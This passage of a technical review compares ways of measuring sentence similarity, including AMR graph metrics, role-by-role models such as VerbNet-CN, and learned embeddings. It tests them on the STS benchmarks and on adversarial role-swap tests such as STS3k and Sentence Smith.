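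To see whether such increases were justified, two annotators examined 100 pairs of graphs that S2match had scored higher than Smatch had. Both judged the newly matched concepts extremely similar in 56% of cases, similar in another 12%, and dissimilar in 25%. One of the doubtful matches was between "usual" and "unusual", whose word vectors have a cosine of 0.6 because the words appear in similar contexts. The graph with "usual" also had a negation, so the two graphs meant nearly the same thing. S2match raised the score by 14 points because the two words' vectors were similar. It compares single concepts, so it can't recognise that a group of nodes in one graph, such as "not" and "usual", means the same as a single node in the other.

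### Comparing neighbourhoods

Opitz, Daza and Frank (2021), in *Weisfeiler-Leman in the BAMBOO*, took up that problem with metrics that compare each node together with its surroundings. They adapted the Weisfeiler-Leman method, a procedure from 1968 for comparing graphs. The simplest version, WLK, works in four steps:

1. Label each node with its concept.
2. Give each node a new label that combines its old one with the labels of its neighbours and of the edges leading to them.
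3. Repeat step 2, so that each label also reflects the neighbours' neighbours.
4. Count how often each label from every round occurs in each graph, and take the cosine of the two lists of counts.

In the standard form of WLK, where a node's own concept stays in its label, "The dog bites the man" yields nine labels, three from each round. The first three are *bite*, *dog* and *man*, and the role-swapped sentence shares all three. The other six don't match, because one graph has a label for a dog that is the ARG0 of biting and the other has one for a dog that is the ARG1. The cosine is 3/9, or 0.33. The paraphrase shares only the label *bite* and gets 1/9, or 0.11. WLK is very fast because it needs no alignment, but if a word appears in only one graph, no label that includes it can match, so replacing a word with a synonym can remove several matches.

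WWLK, where the extra W stands for Wasserstein, replaces the labels with word vectors. Each node starts with the GloVe vector of its concept. In each round, the program mixes in the vectors of its neighbours:

new vector = ½ × (old vector + average of (edge weight × neighbour's old vector))

After two rounds, the program joins each node's three vectors, the initial one and one from each round, into one long vector. The long vectors for "dog" and "hound" end up close together if their word vectors were close and their surroundings are similar. The program then calculates the Wasserstein distance between the two graphs. If the nodes are piles of earth, this is the least work needed to turn one graph's piles into the other's, where the work for each move is the amount of earth moved times the distance between the two vectors. A smaller total means more similar graphs.

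A pile can go to several destinations, so one node can match several. In one pair from the SICK dataset, WWLK matches the concept for playing an instrument with both "make" and "music". Smatch and S2match can't do this because they allow each node only one match. Even so, WWLK ranks the pair only 2,624th out of almost 5,000, while human ratings rank it 331st. WWLK is also faster, because programs can find the optimal set of moves in polynomial time.

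WWLK's weakness is its handling of roles. If every edge has a weight of 1, the vector for "dog" after one round is ½ × (dog + bite) whether the dog is biting or being bitten. The vector for "man" is also the same in both sentences, and "bite" has the same two neighbours, so the distance between "The dog bites the man" and "The man bites the dog" is zero. To avoid this, WWLK gives each type of edge a random weight. If ARG0 gets 0.9 and ARG1 gets 0.4, "dog" has a different vector in each sentence. But if the random weights happen to be nearly equal, the distance between the sentences is again close to zero.

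A third version, WWLK-theta, learns one weight for each type of edge from human similarity ratings. At each step, the training program shifts all the weights slightly in a random direction and then in the opposite one, and adjusts them according to which shift brings the scores closer to the human ratings. WWLK-theta can learn, for example, to give negation a large effect on the distance and an ordinary modifier a small one.

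### BAMBOO

Opitz, Daza and Frank also built BAMBOO, the first benchmark for similarity metrics on AMR graphs. It takes sentence pairs with human judgments from STS-B, SICK and a collection of news sentences labelled as paraphrases or not, and replaces each sentence with the graph that a parser produced. It measures Pearson correlation, which compares the scores themselves and not only their ranks. The main part uses these graphs as they are, and the other three parts change them:

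- *Reify* replaces edges with equivalent nodes. The meaning stays the same, so a good metric's scores should hardly change.
- *Syno* replaces concepts with synonyms, such as "fall" with "decrease" when the subject is prices. This step is less reliable because the program can choose the wrong sense, for instance by replacing a government minister with a priest.
- *Arg* tests role confusion. It takes pairs of paraphrases and exchanges role labels in one of the two graphs, so that "The tiger bites the snake" becomes "The snake bites the tiger". The metric should score the original pair high and the altered pair low.

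The *Arg* test confirms that random weights capture the roles poorly. On the pairs from STS-B, the correlation (multiplied by 100) was 48 for Smatch, 14 for WWLK, 55 for WWLK-theta and 2 for a metric that ignored edges. This part of the test has only 158 pairs, and some of the altered graphs describe absurd events, such as a rock jumping on a tiger. But these metrics ranked in the same order on the pairs from SICK and from the news sentences.

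### VerbNet-CN: comparing role with role

Fodor and colleagues' two models compare the agent of one sentence with the agent of the other, the verb with the verb, and so on, without aligning graphs. "CN" in the models' names stands for ConceptNet, the source of their word vectors, which are fixed like those of GloVe. Fodor and colleagues chose these vectors because they had performed best on tests of word similarity.

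VerbNet-CN processes a pair of sentences as follows:

1. A semantic role labeller finds the VerbNet roles in each sentence.
2. The researchers correct its output by hand where it chose the wrong main verb or labelled similar phrases inconsistently.
3. The program merges the roles into eight categories: verb, agent, patient, theme, time, manner, location and trajectory. A theme is typically something that moves or that someone has, without being changed by the event.
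4. It removes very common words such as "the" and averages the vectors of the remaining words in each role. Words without a role drop out.
5. It calculates the cosine between the two vectors for each role.
6. If a role has no counterpart, a fixed rule pairs it with a different one. For example, if one sentence has an agent but no patient and the other has a patient but no agent, the program compares the agent with the patient.
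7. It combines the results into a weighted average.

The formula for the last step is:

SentSim(s₁, s₂) = Σ βᵢ × RoleSim(rᵢ,₁, rᵢ,₂)

Here rᵢ,₁ and rᵢ,₂ are the vectors for role i in the two sentences, RoleSim is their cosine, and βᵢ is the weight of the role:

| Role | Weight |
|---|---|
| Verb | 3 |
| Agent, patient, theme | 2 each |
| Time, manner, location, trajectory | 0.5 each |

The weights for the first four roles are rounded estimates from a pilot study in which people rated pairs of simple subject-verb-object sentences. The pilot had no sentences with the other four roles, so Fodor and colleagues set those weights by intuition. They did not fit the weights to their main dataset, STS3k, because that would have given VerbNet-CN an unfair advantage over the embeddings. The manual corrections do give VerbNet-CN an advantage, however, since embedding models get no such help. As a check,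 the researchers also had GPT-4 assign the same eight roles.

With the invented word similarities from before, and dividing by the total weight of the three roles in use, the role swap scores:

(3 × 1 + 2 × 0.3 + 2 × 0.3) / 7 = 4.2/7 = 0.60

The paraphrase scores:

(3 × 1 + 2 × 0.8 + 2 × 0.7) / 7 = 6/7 ≈ 0.86

In both "John broke the window" and "The window broke", the window is the patient, so VerbNet-CN compares the window with itself.

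The method's averaging discards word order within a role, so "the man with the dog" and "the dog with the man" give the same vector if both are agents. The rule for unmatched roles can also erase the distinction between agent and patient, which the model is meant to capture. "The dog bites" has only an agent and "The dog was bitten" has only a patient, so the program would compare dog with dog and score the sentences as identical. The model also has no role for negation. Fodor and colleagues designed it for single-clause sentences and left out explicit negation when they built STS3k.

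### AMR-CN: the same idea with a graph

AMR-CN takes its roles from an AMR parser. The program labels each word with its path through the graph. In "The old dog bites the man", "dog" has the label ARG0, and "old" has a label of its own that combines ARG0 with the relation for modifiers. The program averages the word vectors under each label and compares matching labels, as VerbNet-CN does, but then takes a plain average over all n labels found in either sentence:

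SentSim(s₁, s₂) = (1/n) × Σ RoleSim(rᵢ,₁, rᵢ,₂)

For the role swap this gives (1 + 0.3 + 0.3)/3 ≈ 0.53, and for the paraphrase (1 + 0.8 + 0.7)/3 ≈ 0.83.

Without weights, a small detail can change the score a lot. If a label that occurs in only one sentence contributes zero, then "The dog bites the man" and "The old dog bites the man" score 3/4, or 0.75. Adding one adjective would lower the score more than replacing both nouns with synonyms. VerbNet-CN averages "old" into the agent's vector, so the word can affect only that role's share of the score.

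The table shows the results for "The dog bites the man". Scores from different methods aren't on a common scale, so only the order within each row matters.

| Method | "The man bites the dog" | "The hound bites the fellow" |
|---|---|---|
| Smatch | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| WLK | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| S2match | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| VerbNet-CN | 0.60 | 0.86 |
| AMR-CN | 0.53 | 0.83 |

The last three methods rank the paraphrase first, but they are helped by the low similarity between dogs and men. With an invented similarity of 0.7 between "professor" and "student", S2match now aligns "The professor thanks the student" and "The student thanks the professor" by role and gives 0.88, while VerbNet-CN gives 0.83 and AMR-CN gives 0.80. These scores are almost as high as those for the paraphrase about the hound. The methods detect a role swap only through the difference between the words filling each role, so they have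 trouble when the swapped participants are similar.

### What a reader can follow

In VerbNet-CN, a reader can see exactly how much each role contributes to a score. The role swap about the dog falls 0.40 short of a perfect score, with the agent and the patient accounting for 0.20 each. A user who thinks the verb counts for too much can change its weight and recalculate. PropNet's decision tree doesn't allow this, since the effect of a code depends on the questions before it.

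Smatch is equally easy to check because its score is a count of triples and the alignment shows which ones matched. S2match adds one number for each pair of different concepts. WWLK is harder to follow. A reader can see which nodes the program matched and how much each match added to the distance, for instance that matching "carry" to "slice" added a lot. But each node's vector blends several words, so that amount can't be divided neatly between the concept and its surroundings. The weights in WWLK-theta are readable in that each relation has one number.

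Every method that uses word vectors is interpretable only down to the level of words. A reader can't tell from the vectors for "dog" and "hound" why their cosine is 0.8 and not 0.6. Fixed vectors give the same number every time, unlike Doubao's scores in PropNet, but they too have only one entry for both senses of "bank".

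## Scores on the standard similarity benchmarks

On the standard benchmarks, explicit methods score far below learned embeddings, and most also score below a plain average of word vectors, which contains no sentence structure. The low scores may therefore reflect problems with the benchmarks as well as the methods.

### PropNet and sentence encoders

Yang tested PropNet on seven datasets: the yearly SemEval tasks from 2012 to 2016, STS-B, and SICK-R (the similarity ratings from SICK), and compared it with published scores for five learned models. The table includes SBERT, an early transformer encoder for sentences, and AoE-BERT, the strongest of the five. The last column adds Alibaba's open model Qwen3-Embedding-8B, with scores from *The Embedder's Dilemma* (El Assadi, Muennighoff and Lee, 2026), which compares 26 embedding models. All scores are Spearman correlations multiplied by 100.

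| Dataset | PropNet (2025) | SBERT (2019) | AoE-BERT (2024) | Qwen3-Embedding-8B (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STS12 | 47.01 | 70.97 | 75.26 | 87.3 |
| STS13 | 36.33 | 76.53 | 85.61 | 94.0 |
| STS14 | 40.74 | 73.19 | 80.64 | 91.0 |
| STS15 | 34.54 | 79.09 | 86.36 | 94.2 |
| STS16 | 12.06 | 74.30 | 82.51 | 92.5 |
| STS-B | 47.41 | 77.03 | 85.64 | 93.4 |
| SICK-R | 55.35 | 72.91 | 80.99 | 88.4 |
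| Average | 39.06 | 74.89 | 82.43 | 91.5 |

PropNet scores so low on STS16 that its ranking of the pairs is close to random. STS16 consists mostly of forum posts and news, while the sentences in SICK-R, PropNet's best dataset, describe images and videos. Yang found a similar gap within STS-B, where PropNet scored 65 on captions and 20 on forum posts.

On average, AoE-BERT scores 43 points higher than PropNet, and the Qwen3 model scores 52 points higher. Other evaluations also place Qwen3-based models near the top. *On the Robustness of Multilingual Text Embedding Rankings Across Learning Tasks* (2026) puts three of them in the leading group for English similarity, together with llama-embed-nemotron-8b. In *TextME* (2026), a smaller Qwen3 model averages 90.4 on the six datasets other than SICK-R, where PropNet averages 36.3. The developers' report, *Qwen3 Embedding* (2025), gives the 8B model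 a mean of 88.6, but on a different mix of similarity datasets.

Small score differences between publications mean little, because El Assadi and colleagues scored every model on a fixed subset of each dataset, and *ReverseEOL* (2026) reports that two common evaluation programs give inconsistent results. Neither problem could explain a 50-point gap.

El Assadi and colleagues also asked ten generative language models to rate the sentence pairs directly. The best, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, averages 89.6 on the seven datasets. Asking a language model about whole sentences therefore appears far more accurate than asking it only about single words, as PropNet does, but it doesn't produce a record of roles. It is also expensive. Running Gemini on the full benchmark (37 tasks of several kinds) cost $154, compared with about 11 cents for Qwen3-Embedding-8B.

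### Skipped pairs and training data

PropNet's STS-B score leaves out the pairs it couldn't process. Yang says that about 8.7% of STS-B records have no score because of spaCy parsing errors, and excludes them from a breakdown of the test results by type of text. That breakdown covers 1,239 pairs and has an overall correlation of 47.41, the same as in the main comparison. The STS-B test set has 1,379 pairs, so PropNet skipped 140 of them, or about 10%.

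The skipped pairs are probably harder than average for a system that depends on a parser. If PropNet had ranked them at random, and people's ratings of them were spread like their ratings of the other pairs, its correlation would have fallen to about 43. Excluding them therefore makes PropNet look a few points better than it is.

Training also helps PropNet. Yang trained the decision trees for STS-B and the yearly tasks on STS-B's training set, because all these datasets use the same rating rules. For SICK-R, Yang trained separate trees on 4,439 of its pairs. STS-B reuses material from the yearly tasks, so Yang probably trained the trees on some of the STS12–16 test pairs and their human ratings. But the only setting Yang tuned was the minimum number of pairs in a leaf, and Yang cared more about finding weaknesses than raising the score, so a better-tuned tree might score somewhat higher.

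Learned models can have similar advantages. Wada, Hirakawa and colleagues (2025) mention in *Static Word Embeddings for Sentence Semantic Representation* that the training data for GTE, a widely used encoder, includes STS datasets. A high score from such a model is partly evidence that it has learned how raters use these scales.

Yang's comparison with SimCSE, an encoder from 2021, overstates how well PropNet does against supervised models. Yang set out to compare PropNet with such models, but the average given for SimCSE, 76.25, probably belongs to its weaker, unsupervised version. Wada and colleagues tested the supervised version, and their scores for the same seven datasets average 81.6.

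### Graph metrics and role-by-role models

Fodor and colleagues tested AMR metrics, their own two models and several neural encoders on the existing datasets STS-B, SICK, STSS-131 and STR-2022. They did not train any of these systems for the task. STSS-131 has only 131 sentence pairs, written from dictionary definitions, but 64 people rated each pair. STR-2022 has 5,500 pairs from online sources, and eight people rated each.

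The table again shows correlations multiplied by 100. A dash means that Fodor and colleagues give no score.

| Method | STS-B captions | STS-B test | SICK | STSS-131 | STR-2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smatch | 56.5 | – | 50.2 | 65.3 | 43.5 |
| WWLK | 73.8 | – | 63.3 | 82.9 | 61.8 |
| AMR-CN | 39.1 | – | 51.7 | 43.4 | – |
| VerbNet-CN | 56.5 | – | – | – | – |
| Average of word vectors | 80.6 | 68.9 | 59.7 | 87.1 | 61.2 |
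| InferSent | 79.8 | 66.1 | 66.3 | 86.8 | 65.7 |
| DefSent | 90.3 | 81.2 | 78.5 | 94.2 | 77.9 |
| SentBERT | 92.9 | 83.6 | 80.4 | 93.9 | 82.1 |
| OpenAI embeddings | 92.3 | 83.5 | 80.5 | 96.0 | 84.7 |

InferSent is a neural network from 2017 that reads the words in order. DefSent is a transformer trained on about 100,000 words and their dictionary definitions. SentBERT is related to the SBERT model in Yang's comparison but is newer and uses a different transformer, which helps explain why it scores higher on STS-B. S3BERT is SentBERT with additional training on AMR metrics, and it scores within a point of SentBERT on every dataset.

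WWLK scores highest of the explicit methods, 13 to 18 points above Smatch. Much of the gap probably arises because WWLK gives credit for similar words, although it also compares each word's surroundings.

However, word vectors alone don't guarantee a good score. VerbNet-CN uses them and only equals Smatch on captions, and AMR-CN scores even lower. Fodor and colleagues aren't surprised that both models trail transformers, since the two models just average the words in each role. AMR-CN's sensitivity to small details may also explain its poor result on STSS-131, where sentences have 10 to 20 words and therefore many labels that the other sentence in the pair lacks.

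PropNet scores 55 on SICK-R, between Smatch at 50 and WWLK at 63. The comparison is rough because the test pairs may differ, but it doesn't favour PropNet's design. WWLK scored higher without using any human ratings of SICK pairs, although PropNet learned from thousands of them.

### A word average does nearly as well

The word-average score raises the most doubt about the benchmarks. To compute it, Fodor and colleagues removed very common words, averaged the ConceptNet vectors of the rest and compared the averages by cosine. Averaging the vectors this way ignores word order.

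Averaging word vectors still beats every explicit method on captions and STSS-131, and it slightly outscores InferSent on captions and the STS-B test set. DefSent is only 7 to 19 points ahead of it, depending on the dataset. Multiplying the vectors ignores word order just as averaging does, but when Fodor and colleagues tried it, the score on captions fell to 26. Averaging works because the result stays close to the meanings of the individual words.

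Fodor and colleagues conclude that ratings in these datasets mainly reflect how similar the words are. People may well pay attention to structure, but sentences with similar words in these datasets usually also have similar structures. A model that compares only words can therefore get most of the ranking right, so we can't tell from a model's score whether it represents who did what to whom. When Fodor and colleagues wrote sentence pairs in which similar words did not go with similar structures, the word average's correlation with human ratings became negative.

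Wada and colleagues provide further evidence on the seven datasets that Yang used. An average of vectors from fastText, an older word-embedding model, scores 63.3. Wada and colleagues then built better word vectors in three steps:

1. They took 100 sentences containing each word, ran them through the GTE encoder, and averaged the vectors that it produced for the word.
2. They removed the dimensions of variation that did least to distinguish sentences, along with a few dominant ones that turned out to carry irrelevant information.
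3. They adjusted the word vectors so that averages of them reproduced GTE's similarity scores for sentence pairs.

The result is a fixed list with one vector per word. Averages of these vectors score 76.2 on the seven datasets, slightly above SBERT's 74.89 and about six points below GTE. Much of the vectors' quality comes from the encoder, but averaging them still doesn't distinguish a biter from a victim. On an ordinary processor, Wada and colleagues' program took 0.4 seconds on STS15, while GTE took 53.

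This affects how to read PropNet's score. An average of word vectors is fairly transparent, because its cosine splits exactly into one contribution for each pair of words:

cos(a, b) = Σᵢ Σⱼ (aᵢ · bⱼ) / (length of Σaᵢ × length of Σbⱼ)

Here aᵢ and bⱼ are the word vectors from the two sentences, and aᵢ · bⱼ is the sum of the products of their corresponding numbers. A reader can see how much the pair "dog" and "hound" adds to the score, so the word average is about as easy to interpret as VerbNet-CN.

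PropNet scores 24 points below the fastText average, so transparency alone can't explain its poor result. Its coarse codes, padding for extra propositions and many tied scores are more likely causes. The fastText average has none of these, and parsing errors can't affect it.

### Limits of the objection

Lexical similarity is broader than word overlap. A model that only counted shared words would fail on reworded sentences. *PTEB* (2025) tested embedding models on similarity benchmarks after language models had paraphrased the sentences. Scores fell by up to about five points on average, and by about ten on STS12. The largest Qwen3 model fell from 84.9 to 79.9, so it kept most of its score, but some of that score depends on the original wording. Part of the loss may also come from paraphrases that slightly changed the meaning, since people rated the original sentences.

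The datasets also differ in how much they test beyond word meaning. In Wada and colleagues' results, GTE is 4 to 7 points ahead of their word average on six of the datasets, but 11 points ahead on SICK-R. SICK was designed to test how word meanings combine, so a larger gap there makes sense. PropNet also comes closest to a word average on SICK-R, scoring 55 against 60 for fastText. This is only weak evidence that explicit structure is more useful on SICK, because SICK's simple descriptions are also easier to parse.

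Many of the other sentences contain little structure for a structural method to use. Fodor and colleagues found that 3,218 of 6,500 caption sentences were built around the verb "is", such as "A dog is barking". Of 3,000 video-caption sentences, 256 have four words or fewer. The news sentences are full of names and acronyms, and one item in the datasets is "Serrano * ES 4705 D m (2)", which has no predicate or roles to extract.

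### The case for testing on real text

For practical uses of a similarity score, the messy sentences in the benchmarks are a reason to keep those benchmarks. Baidya lists several uses of embeddings, including finding the passage that answers a query, grouping documents and detecting duplicates. People type queries as fragments, and headlines leave out verbs. A program that can't score 10% of its input needs a second method for those cases, and the reported results for the complete system should include them.

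Fodor and colleagues accept much of this. They say their models can't handle multiple clauses, words with several senses, or multiword expressions. They offer the models as a baseline that shows the value of semantic roles, not as replacements for transformers.

Yet a high similarity score doesn't guarantee that a model will be useful in practice. In El Assadi and colleagues' comparison, the embedding model SFR-2 averages 77.9 on similarity, about 11 points below the leaders, but has the best scores of all 36 models on classification and clustering. Baidya found the reverse with two models trained for sentence similarity, which did well on similarity benchmarks but poorly at retrieving documents.

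Fodor and colleagues suggest that such mismatches arise partly because many applications depend on only some aspects of a sentence, while a similarity rating covers all of them. In some applications, the roles matter most. Someone searching the news for companies that sued a regulator doesn't want reports of regulators suing companies. The standard benchmarks contain too few sentence pairs with swapped roles to show which models can tell them apart.

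## Controlled tests in which the words stay and the roles change

A model that compares only words does well on the standard benchmarks, so a test of structure needs sentence pairs with similar words but different meanings. Fodor and colleagues built STS3k to include such pairs. On these pairs, their role-by-role models match human similarity judgments far better than most of the encoders they tested. But the test favors role-by-role models, and newer experiments suggest that tests of this type understate how much structure embeddings capture.

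### How STS3k is built

Fodor and colleagues wrote all 2,800 pairs by hand, following one template with a subject, a verb and an object, plus optional slots for adjectives, an adverb, manner, an indirect object, time and place. The sentences contain no pronouns, proper names, conjunctions, modal verbs or explicit negation. In the 1,065 ordinary pairs, the sentences differ in the usual ways, such as in their verb or subject. The other 1,735 pairs are adversarial, designed to defeat models that only match words.

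| Kind of pair | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1,065 | Malaria infects millions of people each year. / Malaria occurs mostly in tropical countries. |
| Added modifiers | 679 | The cargo plane crashed in the rocky desert near the oasis at night. / The plane crashed in the desert. |
| Double swap | 538 | The professor asked the student for help. / The student asked the professor for help. |
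| Triple swap | 197 | The guard watches the dance. / The dancer guards the watch. (invented) |
| Quadruple swap | 179 | The new government projected increased pay for the firm. / The firm paid for the project with the new government. |
| Paraphrase | 71 | The physician cured the infant. / A doctor healed the baby. (invented) |
| Implicit opposite | 71 | The company hired the engineer. / The company fired the engineer. (invented) |

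The researchers recruited 523 people online and kept the 501 who passed attention checks. Each person rated 110 pairs on a scale from 1 to 7, so each pair got about 20 ratings. The averages are very reliable (0.94 for the adversarial pairs, where 1 is perfect), so noise in the ratings can't explain a model's low score.

People usually rate adversarial pairs with added modifiers as more similar than those with swapped roles, but a word average ranks them in the opposite order. The professor and student sentences contain the same words, so their cosine is 1. The short sentence about the plane has three content words, and the long one has those three plus four more. If the vectors of different words were orthogonal and equally long, the cosine for this pair would be 3/√(3 × 7), or about 0.65.

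### Role-by-role models against encoders

The table shows Spearman correlations with the human ratings, multiplied by 100.

| Model | Ordinary pairs | Adversarial pairs | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of word vectors | 80.0 | −29.1 | 36.8 |
| InferSent | 83.0 | −8.8 | 44.5 |
| SentBERT | 86.6 | 14.5 | 58.0 |
| OpenAI embeddings | 89.0 | 18.4 | 59.8 |
| DefSent | 86.8 | 49.4 | 70.1 |
| Smatch | 66.6 | 2.9 | 42.4 |
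| WWLK | 71.0 | −27.0 | 31.6 |
| AMR-CN | 63.1 | 60.8 | 60.2 |
| VerbNet-CN | 65.2 | 64.7 | 67.2 |

OpenAI's embeddings score best on the ordinary pairs but fall by about 70 points on the adversarial ones. The scores of VerbNet-CN and AMR-CN hardly change, which shows their sensitivity to roles, but these models are the weakest on the ordinary pairs, about 15 points or more below the word average.

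Encoders with low scores can still register some structure. OpenAI's embeddings gave quadruple swaps lower similarities than double swaps, as people did, but otherwise their scores looked much like the word average's. VerbNet-CN ranked all three large groups in the same order as people did, with added modifiers highest, then double swaps, then quadruple swaps.

VerbNet-CN's lead comes partly from detecting swaps and partly from its low weights for time, manner and place. Extra details of this kind barely lower its score, which matters a good deal because 679 pairs in the adversarial part have added modifiers. VerbNet-CN does poorly on paraphrases and implicit opposites. "Hired" and "fired", for example, probably have similar word vectors because they occur in similar contexts, and the model has no other information about the verbs.

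### Why graph metrics fail too

Smatch and WWLK both start from AMR graphs, which record the roles explicitly. They fail because of how they compare the graphs.

Like the word average, Smatch ranks the swap above the added modifiers, because it counts every triple equally. A simple graph of "The professor asked the student for help" has seven triples, five of which match the swapped sentence, for a score of 5/7, or 0.71. The graph of the short plane sentence has five triples, and the long one has about 17. All five match triples in the long graph, but recall is 5/17, which gives an F-score of about 0.45.

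WWLK scores almost as badly as the word average, probably for similar reasons. The swapped sentences have the same concepts, and WWLK distinguishes their roles only through random edge weights. In the plane sentences, the extra concepts have no good match in the shorter graph, which increases the distance.

AMR-CN's good result is harder to explain. If its plain average over labels counted unmatched labels as zero, added modifiers would hurt it as much as they hurt Smatch. But Fodor and colleagues also describe this step as a weighted average over aligned parts of the graphs, in which case added modifiers would lower the score less. In either case, graph quality can't explain the gap, because AMR-CN uses the same parser as the two graph metrics.

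### Training models on the new pairs

The encoders in the table had no training on STS3k. To see whether they could learn the task, Fodor and colleagues first trained small neural networks to predict the human ratings from the sentence embeddings. They compressed each embedding to eight numbers, to match VerbNet-CN's eight role similarities, and tried networks with between 8 and 11,810 parameters.

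When the researchers split the pairs at random into training and test sets, VerbNet-CN scored about 70 with any size of network. The encoders scored only 20 to 30 with the smallest networks but reached 70 to 80 with the largest. When the researchers trained on ordinary pairs and tested on adversarial ones, VerbNet-CN stayed at about 60, while no encoder learned the task. The results were similar with uncompressed embeddings.

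This comparison favours VerbNet-CN, because its eight inputs are already comparisons between the two sentences. Fodor and colleagues describe the encoders' input as the two sentence vectors joined together, so the network must learn to compare them. A network with no hidden layer can only add up weighted inputs, which isn't enough to measure how similar two vectors are. That probably explains part of the encoders' poor results with few parameters.

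In a second experiment, the researchers retrained all of SentBERT's parameters. The table gives approximate correlations on adversarial pairs, again multiplied by 100.

| Training data | SentBERT | VerbNet-CN |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 65 |
| Random sample of all pairs | 80–85 | 80–85 |
| Ordinary pairs only | 40 | 57 |

Fodor and colleagues conclude that the encoders can learn the adversarial pairs from examples but don't generalise to them from ordinary pairs, as a compositional system should. The result with random training data shows that one vector per sentence can be enough for good predictions on these pairs. It doesn't prove that SentBERT learned roles, because it may have learned a shortcut, such as giving low scores to pairs with the same words and high scores when one sentence contains all the words of the other.

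Training on ordinary pairs is a hard test of generalisation. The word average scores 80 on those pairs, so a model trained on them learns to treat sentences with similar words as similar in meaning, which is wrong when the roles change. SentBERT's score still more than doubled after this training. VerbNet-CN had less to learn because its designers had already built in the comparison of agent with agent and patient with patient.

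### How fair the comparison is

DefSent is the main exception to the claim that encoders can't detect role changes. It has no explicit roles, yet it scores 49.4 on the adversarial pairs and beats VerbNet-CN on STS3k as a whole, by 70.1 to 67.2. Adversarial pairs make up 62% of STS3k, and DefSent's lead would probably be wider on a dataset with a smaller share of them. Fodor and colleagues suspect that training on dictionary definitions helps DefSent, since it has to match a single word to a whole sentence, but they say the reason is unclear. DefSent is about as good as SentBERT on ordinary pairs, so the large difference between them on adversarial pairs suggests that an encoder's training matters as well as its architecture.

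VerbNet-CN also had the advantage of hand-corrected roles. Fodor and colleagues give no score for the uncorrected output, so the exact effect of the corrections is unknown. They are unlikely to explain a 46-point lead over OpenAI's embeddings, because VerbNet-CN's adversarial score was still 62.7 when GPT-4 assigned the roles. AMR-CN, whose published procedure has no correction step, scored 60.8.

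The test sentences give VerbNet-CN a bigger advantage. Fodor and colleagues designed both the models and the test, and the slots in the sentence template correspond closely to VerbNet-CN's eight roles. Sentences in forum posts and headlines are rarely so tidy. Leaving out negation also helped VerbNet-CN, which has no role for it. All the encoders date from before 2025, so the results don't show how current ones would do.

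STS3k is good evidence that comparing roles separately captures something these encoders' cosine similarities mostly miss, but weaker evidence that a system needs explicit roles to capture it.

### Sentence Smith: editing a graph to change the meaning

Writing thousands of pairs by hand is slow. Li, Michail and colleagues (2025), in *Sentence Smith*, automated the work by using AMR graphs to produce test sentences. Their program works in four steps:

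1. A parser converts a sentence into an AMR graph.
2. A rule makes one change to the graph.
3. A neural generator turns the edited graph back into a sentence, called a foil.
4. A language inference model compares the foil with the original. The program keeps the foil only if this model is more than 90% confident that the two contradict each other.

Each test item consists of an original sentence, a paraphrase, and a foil that reuses the original's words but swaps their roles. For "The snake bites the tiger", the paraphrase is "A tiger is being bitten by a serpent" and the foil is "The tiger bites the snake". An embedding model passes if it places the original closer to the paraphrase than to the foil. Random guessing would pass 50% of the time.

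Li and colleagues tested 29 embedding models with five types of edit. The failure rate is the share of cases in which a model placed the foil at least as close to the original sentence as it placed the paraphrase.

| Edit | What changes | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Antonym | A word becomes its opposite, such as "near" to "far from" | 30.96% |
| Negation | The rule adds a negation to one concept | 29.17% |
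| Role swap | Two nodes in the graph change places | 20.84% |
| Underspecification | A detail disappears | 10.33% |
| Hypernym | A word becomes more general, such as "snake" to "animal" | 8.69% |

Two annotators checked 200 foils and almost always agreed that the meaning had changed, but they judged between 34% and 45% of the foils less fluent than the originals. The role-swap rule picks two nodes at random, not necessarily an agent and a patient, and some foils come out garbled. In one, the footballers Thibaut Courtois and Sterling become "Thibaut Sterling" and "Courttois". A mangled name gives a model an extra clue to the change, so models might fail more often on clean role swaps.

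The results also depend heavily on how the paraphrases are worded. Li and colleagues used 1,737 items from PAWS, a collection whose paraphrases share about 90% of their words with the originals, and 11,456 items with paraphrases written by ChatGPT, which share about 40%. LaBSE, a multilingual encoder, passed 97% of the PAWS items but only 55% of the ChatGPT ones. For komninos, which averages word vectors, the figures were 91% and 33%. A model that ignores word order can't be good at recognising roles, so the high scores on PAWS are weak evidence that a model captures structure. The best model on the ChatGPT items, sentence-t5-large, passed 82%.

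Models that ranked high on MTEB, a large collection of embedding benchmarks, did not always do well on this test. The two rankings correlated at only 0.54, and the model ranked highest on MTEB came 19th of the 29. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) attributes the uncertainty about negation to MTEB's emphasis on retrieval, classification and clustering.

### When the wording and the meaning pull apart

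In both STS3k and Sentence Smith, the pairs that should score low tend to have more similar wording than the pairs that should score high. A model can therefore fail because it doesn't detect the change in meaning, or because it detects the change but gives more weight to wording. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) separated these two explanations.

Frias argues that the problem arises naturally when people write test pairs, because reversing an instruction means adding or replacing only a word or two, while restating it faithfully in fresh words means replacing nearly all of them. In Frias's material, natural reversals shared about 72% of their words with the original and full restatements shared about 6%. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives an example of how this affects cosines. Two long sentences about research grants differ only in that one has "may" and the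 other "may very well". Their cosine is 0.96, and negating one of them raises it to 0.98.

To avoid this, Frias made four variants of each of 20 instructions, which gave 80 pairs:

| | Similar wording | Different wording |
|---|---|---|
| Same decision | Light rewording | Full restatement |
| Opposite decision | Small edit that reverses it | Reversal in fresh words |

The measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen pair with the same decision has a higher cosine than one with opposite decisions. Guessing gives 0.5, and always ranking the pairs wrongly gives 0. Frias tested nine configurations of seven encoders on two tasks. When Frias compared small reversals with full restatements, as natural test pairs do, the AUROC was exactly 0 in 13 of the 18 cases and never above 0.04. With wording held constant, it ranged from 0.44 to 0.815. For reversals and paraphrases that both stayed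 close to the original wording, the two best encoders reached 0.79 to 0.90.

So some embeddings are sensitive to reversals, and others hardly are. Each cell has only ten pairs per task, and a single annotator labelled them. Most of the pairs are short instructions, and the reversals are not agent-patient swaps, so the results apply to STS3k only by analogy. Still, they suggest that SentBERT's score of 14.5 on the adversarial pairs reflects both weak sensitivity to roles and strong sensitivity to wording. Comparing swapped pairs with paraphrases that have the same word overlap would be a fairer test of sensitivity to roles alone.

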